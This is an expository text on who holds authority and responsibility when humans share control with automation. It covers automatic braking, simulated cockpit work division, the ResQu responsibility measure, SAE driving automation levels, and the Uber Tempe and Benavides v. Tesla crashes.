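Anyone who uses the formulas to choose between warning and braking also has to know the error rates. A test fleet can provide estimates for ordinary traffic. But a broken sensor, like the one that set off MCAS, can keep giving the same false reading, so a low average error rate does little to protect the people in that car.

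The computer made no errors in the experiments, so the drivers who accepted automatic braking had never felt it brake unnecessarily. Their ratings therefore don't reflect its main drawback. A driver whose car has stopped hard on a clear motorway might rate it very differently.

The formulas also assume that the driver is already failing to brake, so they leave out how often that happens. Automatic braking could make it more common if drivers relied on it and paid less attention. With the illustrative numbers, 34% of these cases end in a crash when the car only warns the driver, and 6% do when it brakes automatically. If automatic braking made drivers miss nearly six times as many dangers, there would be about as many crashes as with the warning.

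Regulators in Japan worried that drivers would come to rely on emergency brakes. Inagaki doubts this, because the brakes act for only a few seconds, too short a time for drivers to gain anything by relying on them, and drivers would be risking their lives. But a driver who trusts the brakes can pay less attention throughout the journey. Evidence from warning systems suggests that people do adapt. Itoh reports that some drivers who received early alarms stopped judging the danger for themselves and waited for the alarm, and that they braked significantly later when it failed to sound.

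Itoh and Inagaki tried to avoid this by timing each alarm to the moment when the driver would usually brake. When distracted drivers followed a car that braked very hard, there were ten crashes in 200 trials without an alarm, three with the personal timing and none with earlier alarms. Drivers with the personal timing did not change their braking habits, so it may have kept them alert, but with a few more crashes in the test than earlier alarms.

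### Who has the last word in law

The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances". Inagaki and Sheridan point out that if this means the human must always be in control, automatic braking is not allowed, because the machine analyses the situation, chooses the action and carries it out. Since 2016, an amendment to the convention has accepted systems that influence how a vehicle is driven if they meet international vehicle regulations, or if the driver can override them or switch them off.

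Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, a government programme with carmakers, began in 1991. Its design principles also made the driver responsible for safe driving and required assistance systems to let the driver override them. In 2008, Itoh wrote that Japan still prohibited automatic emergency braking meant to avoid a crash, but allowed carmakers to fit brakes that came on late and reduced the damage. Japan has since made automatic emergency braking compulsory in new vehicles.

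As with MCAS, the chance to override may pass before the driver can use it. Inagaki considers it unrealistic to expect a driver who disagrees with emergency braking to notice what the car is doing, judge it, decide to intervene and act within a few seconds.

HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated vehicles, designed a car that could suggest a change in how much of the driving it did. In normal driving, only the driver could make the change. In an emergency that left the driver too little time to react, the car could take over completely. The driver still had the right to take control back, but had little ability to use it. This broke the designers' own principle that nobody should have more authority than ability. They knowingly accepted the inconsistency because the liability and vehicle rules of the time required that a driver could always override the automation.

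That compromise leaves final authority with the driver, who is least able to use it well at that moment. This may do little harm if the driver does nothing, but a startled driver can undo a correct manoeuvre. In Japanese simulator trials of cars that steer around obstacles automatically, several attempts failed because the driver held the steering wheel.

Emergency braking now often has the authority to act before the driver does. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) describes it as automation that can switch itself on in time-critical conditions and override the human. US regulators want such brakes in all new cars, though in late November 2026 they proposed moving the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the brakes would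 have to intervene at up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian, warn of malfunctions and work better in the dark. These requirements cover what the car can do and when it must act, but they don't settle whose decision stands if the driver presses the accelerator while the car is braking.

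## Simulations and experiments on responsibility without control

The captain of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 was responsible for an aircraft that the pilots could no longer control. A driver whose car brakes by itself may be responsible for a manoeuvre that is over before the driver can judge it. Some researchers have simulated how much extra work being responsible without control gives a person, and others have measured how much a person adds to a machine's decisions.

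### The double bind

David Woods, who later co-wrote the analysis of MCAS as "strong" and "silent" automation, described the problem in 1985. In *Cognitive Technologies*, he imagines a typical expert system, a program that recommends solutions to problems that normally need a specialist. The program controls which data the user must supply, then recommends a solution. The user may be able to ask for an explanation, and finally accepts or overrides the solution. The designers have focused mostly on making the solutions usually correct, and they leave the user to gather the data and catch the bad solutions.

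The user is responsible for the outcome and formally has final authority, but in practice can only accept or reject the program's whole solution. Woods calls this a responsibility/authority double bind and expects users to respond in one of two ways. Some will always reject the program's solution, perhaps by finding reasons to call it unreliable. Others will leave the decision to the program and never override it, because the consequences for them of wrongly overriding it would be too serious.

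Catching a bad solution also takes skill, which users may lose if they no longer solve such problems themselves. They could work out their own answer each time and compare, but then the program saves them no work. Woods quotes a complaint about software for laying out integrated circuits that keeps the engineer out of the process, then stops with five wires unconnected. The engineer doesn't know why the program placed the parts as it did, so has to rethink the whole problem to finish the job.

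A human specialist who takes over a case usually takes over responsibility for it, so the person who referred the case is not in a bind. In Woods's account, a program's user remains responsible, so Woods wants programs to offer evidence that helps the user decide, instead of a finished answer. The essay reports no new experiment but cites earlier studies in which the bind appeared with simpler decision aids and with industrial automation. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) later listed double binds and goal conflicts among the strategic factors that affect people who do hazardous work directly.

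The engineers on the HAVEit car project added ability to the bind. They put the three in order:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should answer for no more of a task than they are allowed to control, and they should be allowed to control no more than they are able to. The engineers argue that it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they are not allowed to control or cannot control, and unwise to give control to someone who cannot use it well. Their everyday example is a parent and a young child crossing a busy road. The child is a poor judge of traffic, so the parent decides when to cross and answers for the result.

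The second step reveals a problem that comparing only responsibility and authority would miss. The crew of Lion Air Flight 610 were responsible for the aircraft and were allowed to stop MCAS, so their responsibility did not exceed their authority. But their authority exceeded their ability, because they did not know about MCAS and had little time. The HAVEit engineers count available time as part of ability.

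The ordering only sets upper limits. If a designer reduces each person's responsibility to fit their ability, nobody may be left to answer for part of the task. The engineers acknowledge that there is also pressure to assign more responsibility, since people often blame someone who had the ability and authority to prevent harm and did nothing.

An authority–responsibility mismatch is milder than a double bind. A pilot who is responsible for the altitude while the autopilot controls it faces a mismatch, but not a double bind if the pilot can notice a fault and take over in time. The mismatch still burdens the pilot, who has to keep checking the autopilot.

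### Counting mismatches in a simulated cockpit

In *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck*, a Georgia Tech report for NASA, Johnson counted mismatches and the pilot's work in simulated approaches to Los Angeles. No human pilots took part. A program started each flight at about 31,000 feet, called for actions as the aircraft descended, and stopped at 150 feet on the final approach.

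The researchers compared four ways of dividing the work between the pilot and the autoflight system, which includes the autopilot and the flight computer. They tested each division with every combination of three pilot styles, three limits on how many tasks the pilot could handle at once, and ten versions of the traffic and weather, for a total of 360 simulated flights. The table shows the average number of pilot actions per flight in the 120 runs with practically no limit on simultaneous tasks.

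| Division of work | What the pilot mainly does | Functions the automation performs while the pilot answers for them | Mean pilot actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | Confirms clearances that the automation receives, and monitors the flight | 3: vertical profile, waypoints, communication with controllers | 543 |
| Mostly automated | Receives clearances, enters them in the flight computer, and monitors | 2: vertical profile, waypoints | 544 |
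| Mixed | Manages the descent while the flight computer follows the route | 1: waypoints | 902 |
| Mostly manual | Chooses the heading, speed and rate of descent for the autopilot to hold | 0 | 773 |

The zero in the last row depends on the assumption that an autopilot can be responsible for basic tasks it performs. In all four divisions of work, the autopilot controls heading, airspeed and vertical speed. The researchers reasoned that it may also count as responsible for these tasks if regulators have certified it for them. If only people can be responsible, the pilot would be responsible for these three functions too, and the counts would become 6, 5, 4 and 3. The order would stay the same, but every division would have mismatches.

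The pilot's total work did not rise with the number of mismatches. The mixed division had only one mismatch but required the most actions, because the pilot had to set targets by hand, as in the mostly manual division, and also watch the flight computer, as in the mostly automated one. The two most automated divisions required significantly fewer actions than the mixed one, but did not differ significantly from the mostly manual one.

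Automation reduced the pilot's busy time proportionally less than it reduced the number of actions, because the remaining actions took longer. Total duration differed significantly only between the highly automated and mixed divisions, with the pilot busy for about a third less time in the highly automated one. These significance tests deserve little weight, because the variation between runs came from pilot styles and scenarios the researchers chose, not from a sample of real pilots.

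Automation did change the kind of work. In the two most automated divisions, most of the pilot's actions were monitoring. For the vertical profile, the pilot had to confirm the target altitude and speed. For the waypoints, the pilot had to follow the aircraft's progress, check the distance to the next waypoint and confirm that it was the right one.

The simulated pilot also usually gave monitoring a lower priority than flying tasks and operating the equipment. When the researchers capped the number of tasks the pilot could handle at once, the pilot delayed or interrupted monitoring first, especially in the more automated divisions. The pilot remained responsible for the automated functions even while not checking them. Because the researchers chose the priorities, this result cannot show how often real pilots stop checking, but it does show that a pilot who puts urgent tasks first will neglect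 the automation at the busiest moments.

One scenario comes close to a double bind. The controller's clearance to descend comes more than five minutes later than normal, but the pilot still has to meet the altitude limits along the route. In the two most automated divisions, the flight computer limits the descent to a preset rate, usually lower than the aircraft could manage. The pilot could change the preset, but the researchers assumed that the pilot would not notice it, to represent how hard such systems are to understand. The pilot therefore has final authority over the descent and is responsible for it, but doesn't know what is limiting its rate. In the other two divisions, the pilot controls the rate of descent more directly.

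*Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014) applies such measures to a simulated descent. It lists mismatches as one of eight possible problems with a division of work. The others include workload, automation that interrupts people, and automation working outside the conditions it was built for. Improving one measure can worsen another, according to the paper. In the Los Angeles figures, for example, moving from the mostly automated to the mixed division removed one mismatch but raised the mean number of pilot actions by about two-thirds.

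### Changing who performs and who answers

In the Los Angeles simulation, the number of mismatches changed only when the pilot took over work from the automation, so it is hard to separate the effect of performing a task from the effect of being responsible for it. Ijtsma and colleagues varied the two independently. They use "authority" to mean being assigned to carry out a task, so their simulation does not test who would prevail in a disagreement.

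The researchers simulated three aircraft arriving at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, with three flight crews and one controller. Two aircraft came from the east, 60 seconds apart, and had to merge with one from the west. The researchers grouped the work into eight blocks, such as speed control and managing the route. They drew up five ways to divide the performance of these blocks between the controller and the crews, from everything on the ground to everything in the air, and used the same five divisions for responsibility. Pairing each division of performance with each division of responsibility gave 25 arrangements. In only five of these was the party performing each block also responsible for it.

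Giving the crews more tasks increased their work and reduced the controller's. Monitoring appeared wherever one party performed a task and another was responsible for it. When the researchers added tasks and monitoring together, responsibility affected the total demand on each party more than performing the tasks did. A controller who hands speed control to the crews but remains responsible for it therefore still has to monitor it.

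The program automatically created a monitoring action every time one party acted and another was responsible. The study therefore estimates how much monitoring this arrangement adds, but could not have tested whether it adds any. The researchers also assumed perfect workers, who act at once, make no errors and check every action they are responsible for. Real controllers would probably check only some actions, and the Los Angeles pilot skipped checks when busy. On the other hand, the monitoring actions were empty placeholders, while checking a real aircraft takes time and attention.

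It is not clear why responsibility should weigh more than performance. Suppose every action triggers exactly one check by the responsible party. A controller who performs 100 actions and answers for none has 100 things to do, as does one who answers for 100 actions and performs none. One who both performs and answers for the same 100 actions still has only 100 things to do. Under this rule, responsibility and performance would count equally, so the extra weight of responsibility must come from another feature of the simulation, which the paper does not identify. The safer conclusion is that responsibility adds substantial work.

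The arrangements also differed in how much information the parties had to exchange. Crews and the controller needed a great deal of information to coordinate when they shared the tasks about equally, while a party that performed every task needed little. Mismatches added to this exchange. Totals can also hide short peaks in work. In one arrangement, the controller's work was concentrated between 350 and 480 seconds into the run, and heavy monitoring began at three moments.

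Both simulations show what a responsible person has to do, but they don't measure whether the monitoring would do any good or how much that person could change. The simulated checks never find a fault, and nobody has to persuade or overrule a machine.

### Measuring a person's contribution

The ResQu model, which Douer and Meyer built to measure causal responsibility, addresses the second question. It calculates the share of the outcome that only the human contributes, on average over many future cases. The calculation uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty from information theory:

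H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that X takes the value x. If a worker accepts half of all items and rejects the other half, the entropy of the worker's action is 1 bit. If the worker accepts everything, the entropy is 0 because the action is always the same.

For an alert system, let Y be the machine's signal and X the person's action. The measure is the uncertainty about the person's action that remains once the signal is known, divided by the uncertainty there was to begin with:

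Responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

H(X,Y) is the joint entropy of the action and the signal. The result is 0 if the signal completely determines the person's action and 1 if the action is independent of the signal. The general model replaces X with the final outcome and Y with everything the machine senses, computes and decides.

Suppose a light turns red for items that may be defective and green for the rest, and a worker makes the final decision on 100 items:

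| | Worker rejects | Worker accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | 45 | 5 |
| Green light | 5 | 45 |

The light is red half of the time and the worker rejects half of the items, so H(Y) and H(X) are both 1 bit. The four cells have probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, which give a joint entropy of about 1.47 bits. The worker's responsibility is (1.47 − 1) / 1, or about 47%.

The worker scores 47% despite following the light on 90 of the 100 items, so the score is not the share of decisions that the worker changed. The score falls steeply as agreement nears 100%. A worker who went against the light on only one item in a hundred, equally often in each direction, would score about 8%.

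The formula also gives results that don't fit the usual meaning of "responsibility". A worker who ignored the light and tossed a coin would score 100%, because the formula doesn't measure how good a contribution is. A worker who always did the opposite of the light would score 0, because the light would still predict every action. If the worker and the light were both always right, the worker would again score 0, even though the worker would have made the same decisions alone. Reversing the roles in the formula would give the light 0 as well. The counterfactual pivotality model gives some responsibility to each of two managers who both sign a purchase, but ResQu counts only what the person adds beyond the machine, so whatever both could have done counts as the machine's share.

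Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or not, with a human operator who also has some information. They assume that the operator is perfectly rational, knows how accurate the machine is, and values hits and mistakes as its designers do. In their calculations, the operator's share of responsibility falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and is close to 0 once it is more than three times as good. Yet the operator has final authority and may overrule the machine on every object.

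They also compare an operator who must approve each engagement with one who can only stop it before it happens, which correspond to Miller's approval and override grades of authority. The two operators get the same score because they have the same information and the same best decision. However, the model leaves out time. An operator with three seconds to stop a missile may not have time to use that information, whereas an operator who must approve the launch can take longer.

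Someone who contributes very little can therefore satisfy rules that require human involvement. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) gives the example of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An institution can comply by having an employee make the final decision. But an employee who relies on the system's information and always accepts its result scores 0 on the paper's measure of responsibility.

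The model also assumes that the person and the machine behave the same way over time, so it does not cover people who are still learning or a sensor that breaks halfway through a flight. Because it averages over future cases, it cannot measure how much an operator contributed to a particular accident. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer et al., 2023) develops three further measures for events that have already happened.

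### What people did with the lights

Douer and Meyer tested the predictions by having students at Tel Aviv University play factory inspectors. Each item appeared on a screen as a rectangle, and the student had to decide whether it was intact or defective. Defective items were taller on average, but the heights overlapped, so students could not be certain. A red or green light showed the machine's classification. Forty percent of the items were defective. Students gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

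The researchers varied the difficulty of the students' task by changing how much the heights overlapped, and they also varied the accuracy of the light. The weak light caught 69% of defects and wrongly flagged 31% of intact items, while the strong light caught 87% and wrongly flagged 13%. The first experiment had 60 students, half with an easy task and half with a hard one, and each worked with both lights for 100 items. Only the last 50 counted towards their assessed performance.

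A second experiment with 30 students used only the hard task and compared two strong lights. One matched the students' own incentives. The other was just as good at telling defective items from intact ones, but its designers had set it to be extremely cautious. It missed almost no defects and flagged 65% of intact items, so about half of its red lights were wrong.

| Experiment | Student's task | Light | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
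|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| First | Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| First | Easy | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| First | Easy | Strong | 47% | 60% |
| Second | Hard | Strong, matching incentives | 12% | 43% |
| Second | Hard | Strong, very cautious | 73% | 85% |

The predictions ranked the conditions well, with a correlation of 0.98 between the predicted and average measured shares across the six conditions. Despite this high correlation, the values did not always agree, and students with the hard task and the matching strong light contributed almost four times the model's recommended amount.

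In that condition of the first experiment, the students' extra contribution made the results worse. Students and light together distinguished the items less well than the light did alone, so the students would have done better by always following the light. Douer and Meyer attribute this to the students overrating their own ability.

The finding makes Woods's double bind look harder to escape. Woods treats a user who never overrides the machine as having given up the decision. For these students, though, almost complete obedience was the best policy, and they lost points by using their own judgement. But the light never broke and was never given a kind of item its designers had not expected. Woods worries about those situations because a person who has stopped judging may not notice that the machine is wrong. An operator who almost always defers will get better results while the machine works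 normally, but may be less able to help when it fails.

A designer can change how much a person contributes without changing anyone's permissions. Changing the cautious light's threshold for showing red raised the students' share from 43% to 85%. Woods pointed out in 1985 that a machine's evidence quickly loses value if the machine leans towards one answer, even if it is a sensitive detector. Consistent with this, the students rated the cautious light's ability at 3.6 out of 7 and the matching light's at 5.9, although the two were equally good at telling the items apart.

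### How people judged their share

After working with each light, the students rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7. They answered three questions: whether they had used the light, whether they had relied on it more than on themselves, and whether they could have done as well without it. Students with the hard task rated their contribution at 4.3 with the weak light and 2.5 with the strong one. Students with the easy task rated it at 4.9 and 3.9, respectively.

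Across the six conditions of the two experiments, the average ratings and the average measured shares had a correlation of 0.943. Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged their contribution quite accurately. The correlation supports this for groups but not necessarily for individuals, because averaging the answers within each condition removes most of the disagreement between people. It also shows only that average ratings tended to be higher where people contributed more. A rating of 2.5 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular percentage, so the ratings can't show whether people thought they had contributed 20% or 50%.

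People seem to have based these judgements mainly on how good they thought the light was. In a statistical analysis of the first experiment, the students' opinion of the light explained more of the link between the predicted share and their ratings than their actual contribution did. Judging this way works as long as people can tell how good a machine is. In the experiment they saw "correct" or "incorrect" after every decision, but many real operators don't get this feedback.

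A sixth question asked whether a human aided by the system "remains responsible for the classification process". Students with the hard task and the strong light gave this 4.3 on average, although they rated their own contribution at 2.5. In every condition of the first experiment, the answer was at least one point higher than the rating of their own contribution. Douer and Meyer rescaled both sets of answers and concluded that students judged other people much as they judged themselves. Given the wording, students may instead have thought that the inspector still had a duty to get the classification right, even when the light contributed most to it. The questions did not separate assigned responsibility from causal responsibility, so we cannot tell from the experiment which one the students had in mind.

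When something has gone wrong, other people's judgements of responsibility matter more than the operator's own, because the operator rarely decides who gets the blame. Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, therefore tested 60 engineering students in pairs. One student did the hard inspection task with the weak light and the strong one, while the other sat behind and watched everything the first student saw and did. With the strong light, the students doing the task again contributed more than the model recommended, 49% against a predicted 12%. With the weak light, they contributed 81% against a predicted 69%.

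Both members of a pair recognised that the person had contributed less with the strong light, but the observers saw a smaller difference:

| Who judged the contribution of the student doing the task | With the weak light | With the strong light |
|---|---|---|
| The student doing the task | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| The observer | 4.2 | 3.1 |

At the end, each student also said which light the person doing the task had relied on more. Those who had done the task said they had relied much more on the strong light, while the observers said the people doing the task had relied on it only slightly more.

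Students doing the task rated their own ability above the weak light's, although the two were equally good. When the weak light came first, observers instead rated it slightly above the person. Students and observers could therefore attribute the same mistakes to different causes.

Douer and Meyer warn that managers may blame operators who were right to trust a machine. The observers in the experiment were students with nothing at stake, and they had watched every decision, which few managers do. But the researchers had also found, when they applied ResQu to a factory control room, that managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the operators' contribution justified. Douer and Meyer suggest showing operators and managers how well the person and the machine each perform and how much the person contributes. Those figures would help a manager judge what an operator caused,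 but the manager would still have to look at the operator's assigned duties to decide whether any were neglected.

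## Driving automation levels and who is liable for a crash

Much of traffic law assumes that a person does all the driving. When a car does part of the work, people often use its "level of driving automation" to find out what the driver still had to do. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as *J3016*, defines these levels. The levels describe how a maker intends a person and a car to divide the driving, but they do not settle who is liable for a crash.

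### What a level assigns

*J3016* covers only the moment-to-moment work of driving, not choosing a destination. Its six levels depend on who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road and responds to it, who takes over when something fails, and whether the feature works only in certain conditions, such as on motorways or in slow traffic.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over on failure | Conditions of use |
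|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | – |
| 1: Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional | System | System | A person who must be ready | Limited |
| 4: High | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The person's job changes most between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 car may steer and keep its distance for an hour, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. At level 3 the person may stop watching, but must respond when the car signals them to take over. At level 4 no one has to be ready to take over. If the car fails or reaches the limit of the conditions it is designed for, it brings itself to what SAE calls a "minimal risk condition", for example by stopping on the hard shoulder with its hazard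 lights on.

An automation level describes the feature in use, not the whole car. One car might offer level 1 cruise control, a level 2 motorway feature, a level 3 feature for traffic jams and level 4 parking. Features at the same level can run for very different lengths of time. A level 4 parking feature may run for two minutes, while a level 4 taxi may run all day.

The levels partly cover final authority. Up to level 3, the system must hand back the driving as soon as the person asks for it, but at levels 4 and 5 it may delay. For example, SAE says a car in a fast convoy with small gaps may leave the convoy first, because a human driver might not be able to keep such a short distance. But the levels don't count automatic emergency braking, because it acts only for moments, so a car that can overrule its driver in an emergency may still be at level 0.

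SAE International also warns that the numbers are labels and not a ranking, so level 4 is not "better" than level 2. Inagaki made the same point in the 2018 lecture on automated driving and suggested "modes" would have been a better word than "levels".

### A level states an intention

The manufacturer assigns the level. According to SAE, no amount of testing can conclusively establish it, because the level describes what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. Poor performance by the car or the person doesn't change it. A level 3 user who has fallen asleep still has the role of the person who must be ready to take over, and a driver who ignores the road at level 1 is still the driver. A prototype feature that its manufacturer intends for level 4 is at level 4 even in a test car with an employee watching over it.

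SAE describes the levels as "technical rather than legal". It hoped lawmakers would use them to define which vehicles a law covers, but any duty would then come from the law. A level comes close to assigning responsibility because it specifies each party's job, but it doesn't specify who is accountable if that job isn't done.

The label can still influence that answer. A company that calls its feature level 2 is also saying that the customer must watch the road, and it may later be a defendant in a case about whether the customer did. Buyers may not know what they are required to do at level 2. The carmakers' group Auto Innovators (2022) wrote to SAE of "persistent confusion" among consumers and policymakers about the human driver's responsibility at level 2 compared with levels 3 to 5.

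### When nobody takes over at level 3

Level 3 depends on a person who isn't watching the road but can take over when asked. Inagaki calculates that if the car gives ten seconds' notice, it will travel 167 metres in that time at 60 km/h, or 333 metres at 120 km/h, while the person works out what is happening. Inagaki also asks whether such a person is free of the legal duty to foresee and avoid harm or could still be found negligent, which the definition of level 3 doesn't settle.

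Inagaki and Sheridan concentrated on the person who does not respond. Under the 2016 edition of *J3016*, a level 3 system switches itself off "an appropriate time" after its request. If the person has done nothing by then, nobody is driving. They compared that arrangement with three others, which they derived from the 1978 scale:

| What the car tells the person | What happens if the person does nothing |
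|---|---|
| Take over within a set time (SAE's version) | The system switches off when the time is up |
| Take over, and the system will switch off once you have | The system keeps driving and tries to reach a safe stop |
| Take over within a set time, or refuse | The system switches off when the time is up, but a refusal makes it head for a safe stop |
| Take over now, the system is switching off | The system switches off at once |

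Let *a* be the value of a successful takeover by the person, *b* the value of the car's own attempt to reach a safe stop, and *c* the cost of a car that nobody controls. Let R be the probability that the person takes over and N the probability that the person does not, so that R + N = 1. The expected values of the first two arrangements are:

U(SAE's version) = aR − cN

U(the system keeps driving) = aR + bN

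The version that keeps driving is better than SAE's by (b + c)N. Suppose *a* is 10, *b* is 8 and *c* is 100, and nine people in ten take over in time. SAE's version is then worth 9 − 10 = −1, and the version that keeps driving is worth 9 + 0.8 = 9.8. The version with an option to refuse falls in between, at 9 + 0.4 − 5 = 4.4 if half of those who fail to take over refuse explicitly. Switching off at once is the worst of the four because it leaves the least time to respond.

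The ranking assumes only that the car's own attempt to stop is better than no control at all. It doesn't show that the attempt will be safe. A car may issue a request for help because a sensor has failed, in which case *b* could be low. Inagaki and Sheridan also assume that people respond equally often to the first two messages, but drivers who know that the car can handle the situation might respond less often. With the same illustrative numbers, a fall in responses from 90% to 70% would lower the value only from 9.8 to 9.4, so the conclusion would still hold.

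They concluded that level 3, as SAE defined it in 2016, was not a sensible target for development. The best arrangement fell outside level 3 because the car handled the failure, and they argued that it also fell outside level 4 because the person was still expected to respond. They wanted SAE to widen level 3 or to restore a category from its 2014 edition, in which the car asked for help and handled the situation itself if none came.

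SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists a clearer line between levels 3 and 4 as the chief change. A level 3 feature may now handle some failures itself, and a level 4 feature may prompt the person inside to take over. A level 3 car may also stop in its lane and switch on its hazard lights if its user ignores a request to take over. However, SAE treats this stop as an extra outside the levels, so one level 3 car may stop if its user is asleep while another just disengages. If a car could always bring itself to a safe stop, SAE would class it as level 4.

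The remaining difference between such cars is the role of the person inside. Someone asleep in a level 4 car is a passenger doing nothing wrong, but someone asleep in a level 3 car is failing to stay ready to take over, and might be blamed even if both cars stopped equally safely.

### The wider criticism and SAE's reply

Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, object to the whole scheme, and to level 2 above all. They compare driving at level 2 to working in a team of two where only your teammate has the instructions. You know only that the teammate may fail without notice, that you must then finish the job immediately, and that any failure will be entirely your fault.

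In "leftover allocation", engineers automate whatever the technology allows and leave the rest to a person. The remaining tasks may not add up to a job that anybody can do. A level 2 driver mostly monitors, and researchers have known since the 1950s that people cannot keep that up for long. The driver's workload is very low until something goes wrong and then rises sharply. They also have to decide when to use the system, although much of what it depends on is hidden from them.

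SAE's definitions partly support Canellas and Haga. *J3016* has a column for the human's role at every level, so the scheme covers more than what the machine does, contrary to what they suggest from the names of the levels. But the first entry in that column at level 2 is to perform "the remainder" of the driving, which is almost by definition leftover allocation. SAE's later history of the standard, *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), describes how it started as common terminology and expanded to recognise human roles.

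SAE's reply is in *J3016* itself, which classifies features, imposes no requirements and implies no judgement about how well a system performs. On this view, critics who think level 2 cars are dangerous should complain to whoever built them or allowed them on the road. That is a good defence of SAE but not of the regulators. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted the levels as its own categories, and Canellas and Haga note that many US states allowed cars up to level 2 without formal regulation, so a descriptive category can determine whether anyone checks a car.

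Canellas and Haga give strong evidence that people monitor automation badly, but much weaker evidence that the levels caused carmakers to rely on monitoring. A company might have built the same feature even if SAE had never defined the levels. Their legal argument, however, does not depend on the levels. They write that a designer can be liable if scientists already knew of a systematic link between that kind of accident and a precaution the designer did not take. By that test, a driver's inattention does not excuse the maker, because the maker could have expected it.

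### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to monitor the car and step in if needed. Uber intended the system to work eventually without a driver, and SAE's rule would set the automation level by that intention, not by the employee's presence. The employee's job still included a duty to watch the road.

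The operator was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path, partly because its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving, and had programmed the system to wait one second before braking hard in case of a false alarm.

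The board concluded that the probable cause of the crash was that the operator was distracted by the phone and so failed to monitor the road. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, overseeing its operators weakly and failing to guard against their complacency, and it traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

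The criminal outcomes were much more lopsided than that list. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. Neither the settlement nor the conviction followed from how much of the driving the car was doing. The board's task is to prevent accidents, and US law bars its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

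### Benavides v. Tesla

The driver in the next case was a customer, and both sides accepted that the car was at level 2. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. Off the highway, Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph. McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph, but some of Autopilot kept working. He then dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

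The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's pre-trial ruling, *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), records facts that look very good for Tesla. McGee accepted that driving safely was the driver's job even with Autopilot on, and that the intersection was in clear view for at least 1,000 feet. The parties agreed that McGee had not fulfilled the role of a level 2 driver, and that doing so could have avoided or lessened the crash. The case continued despite these facts because the automation level did not settle liability.

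According to the same ruling, the car detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but neither sounded an alert nor braked. The ruling also states that the owner's manual restricted Autopilot's steering to highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers switch it on along roads like this one. SAE expects level 3 and 4 features to enforce their own conditions of use, but not level 2 features.

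In three months of ownership, McGee had also received 23 "strikeouts", which lock an inattentive driver out of Autopilot. McGee often regained access by pulling over and shifting into park, then back into drive. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict McGee's use of the feature. NHTSA later described a mismatch in Autopilot between "weak usage controls" and "high control authority".

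The judge held that the admissions by McGee, the driver, did not make him solely responsible, partly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). The judge dismissed the claims of faulty manufacture and misrepresentation but sent the claims of defective design and failure to warn to a jury.

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Tesla had to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. The percentages are a judgement of fault, whereas the ResQu score estimates how much a person adds to a machine's decisions over many cases.

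The effect of such a split depends on who is suing. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), most people who had died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing, so the same mistakes and percentages that led to the $242 million verdict could have cost Tesla nothing if the driver had been the one suing.

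### The appeal

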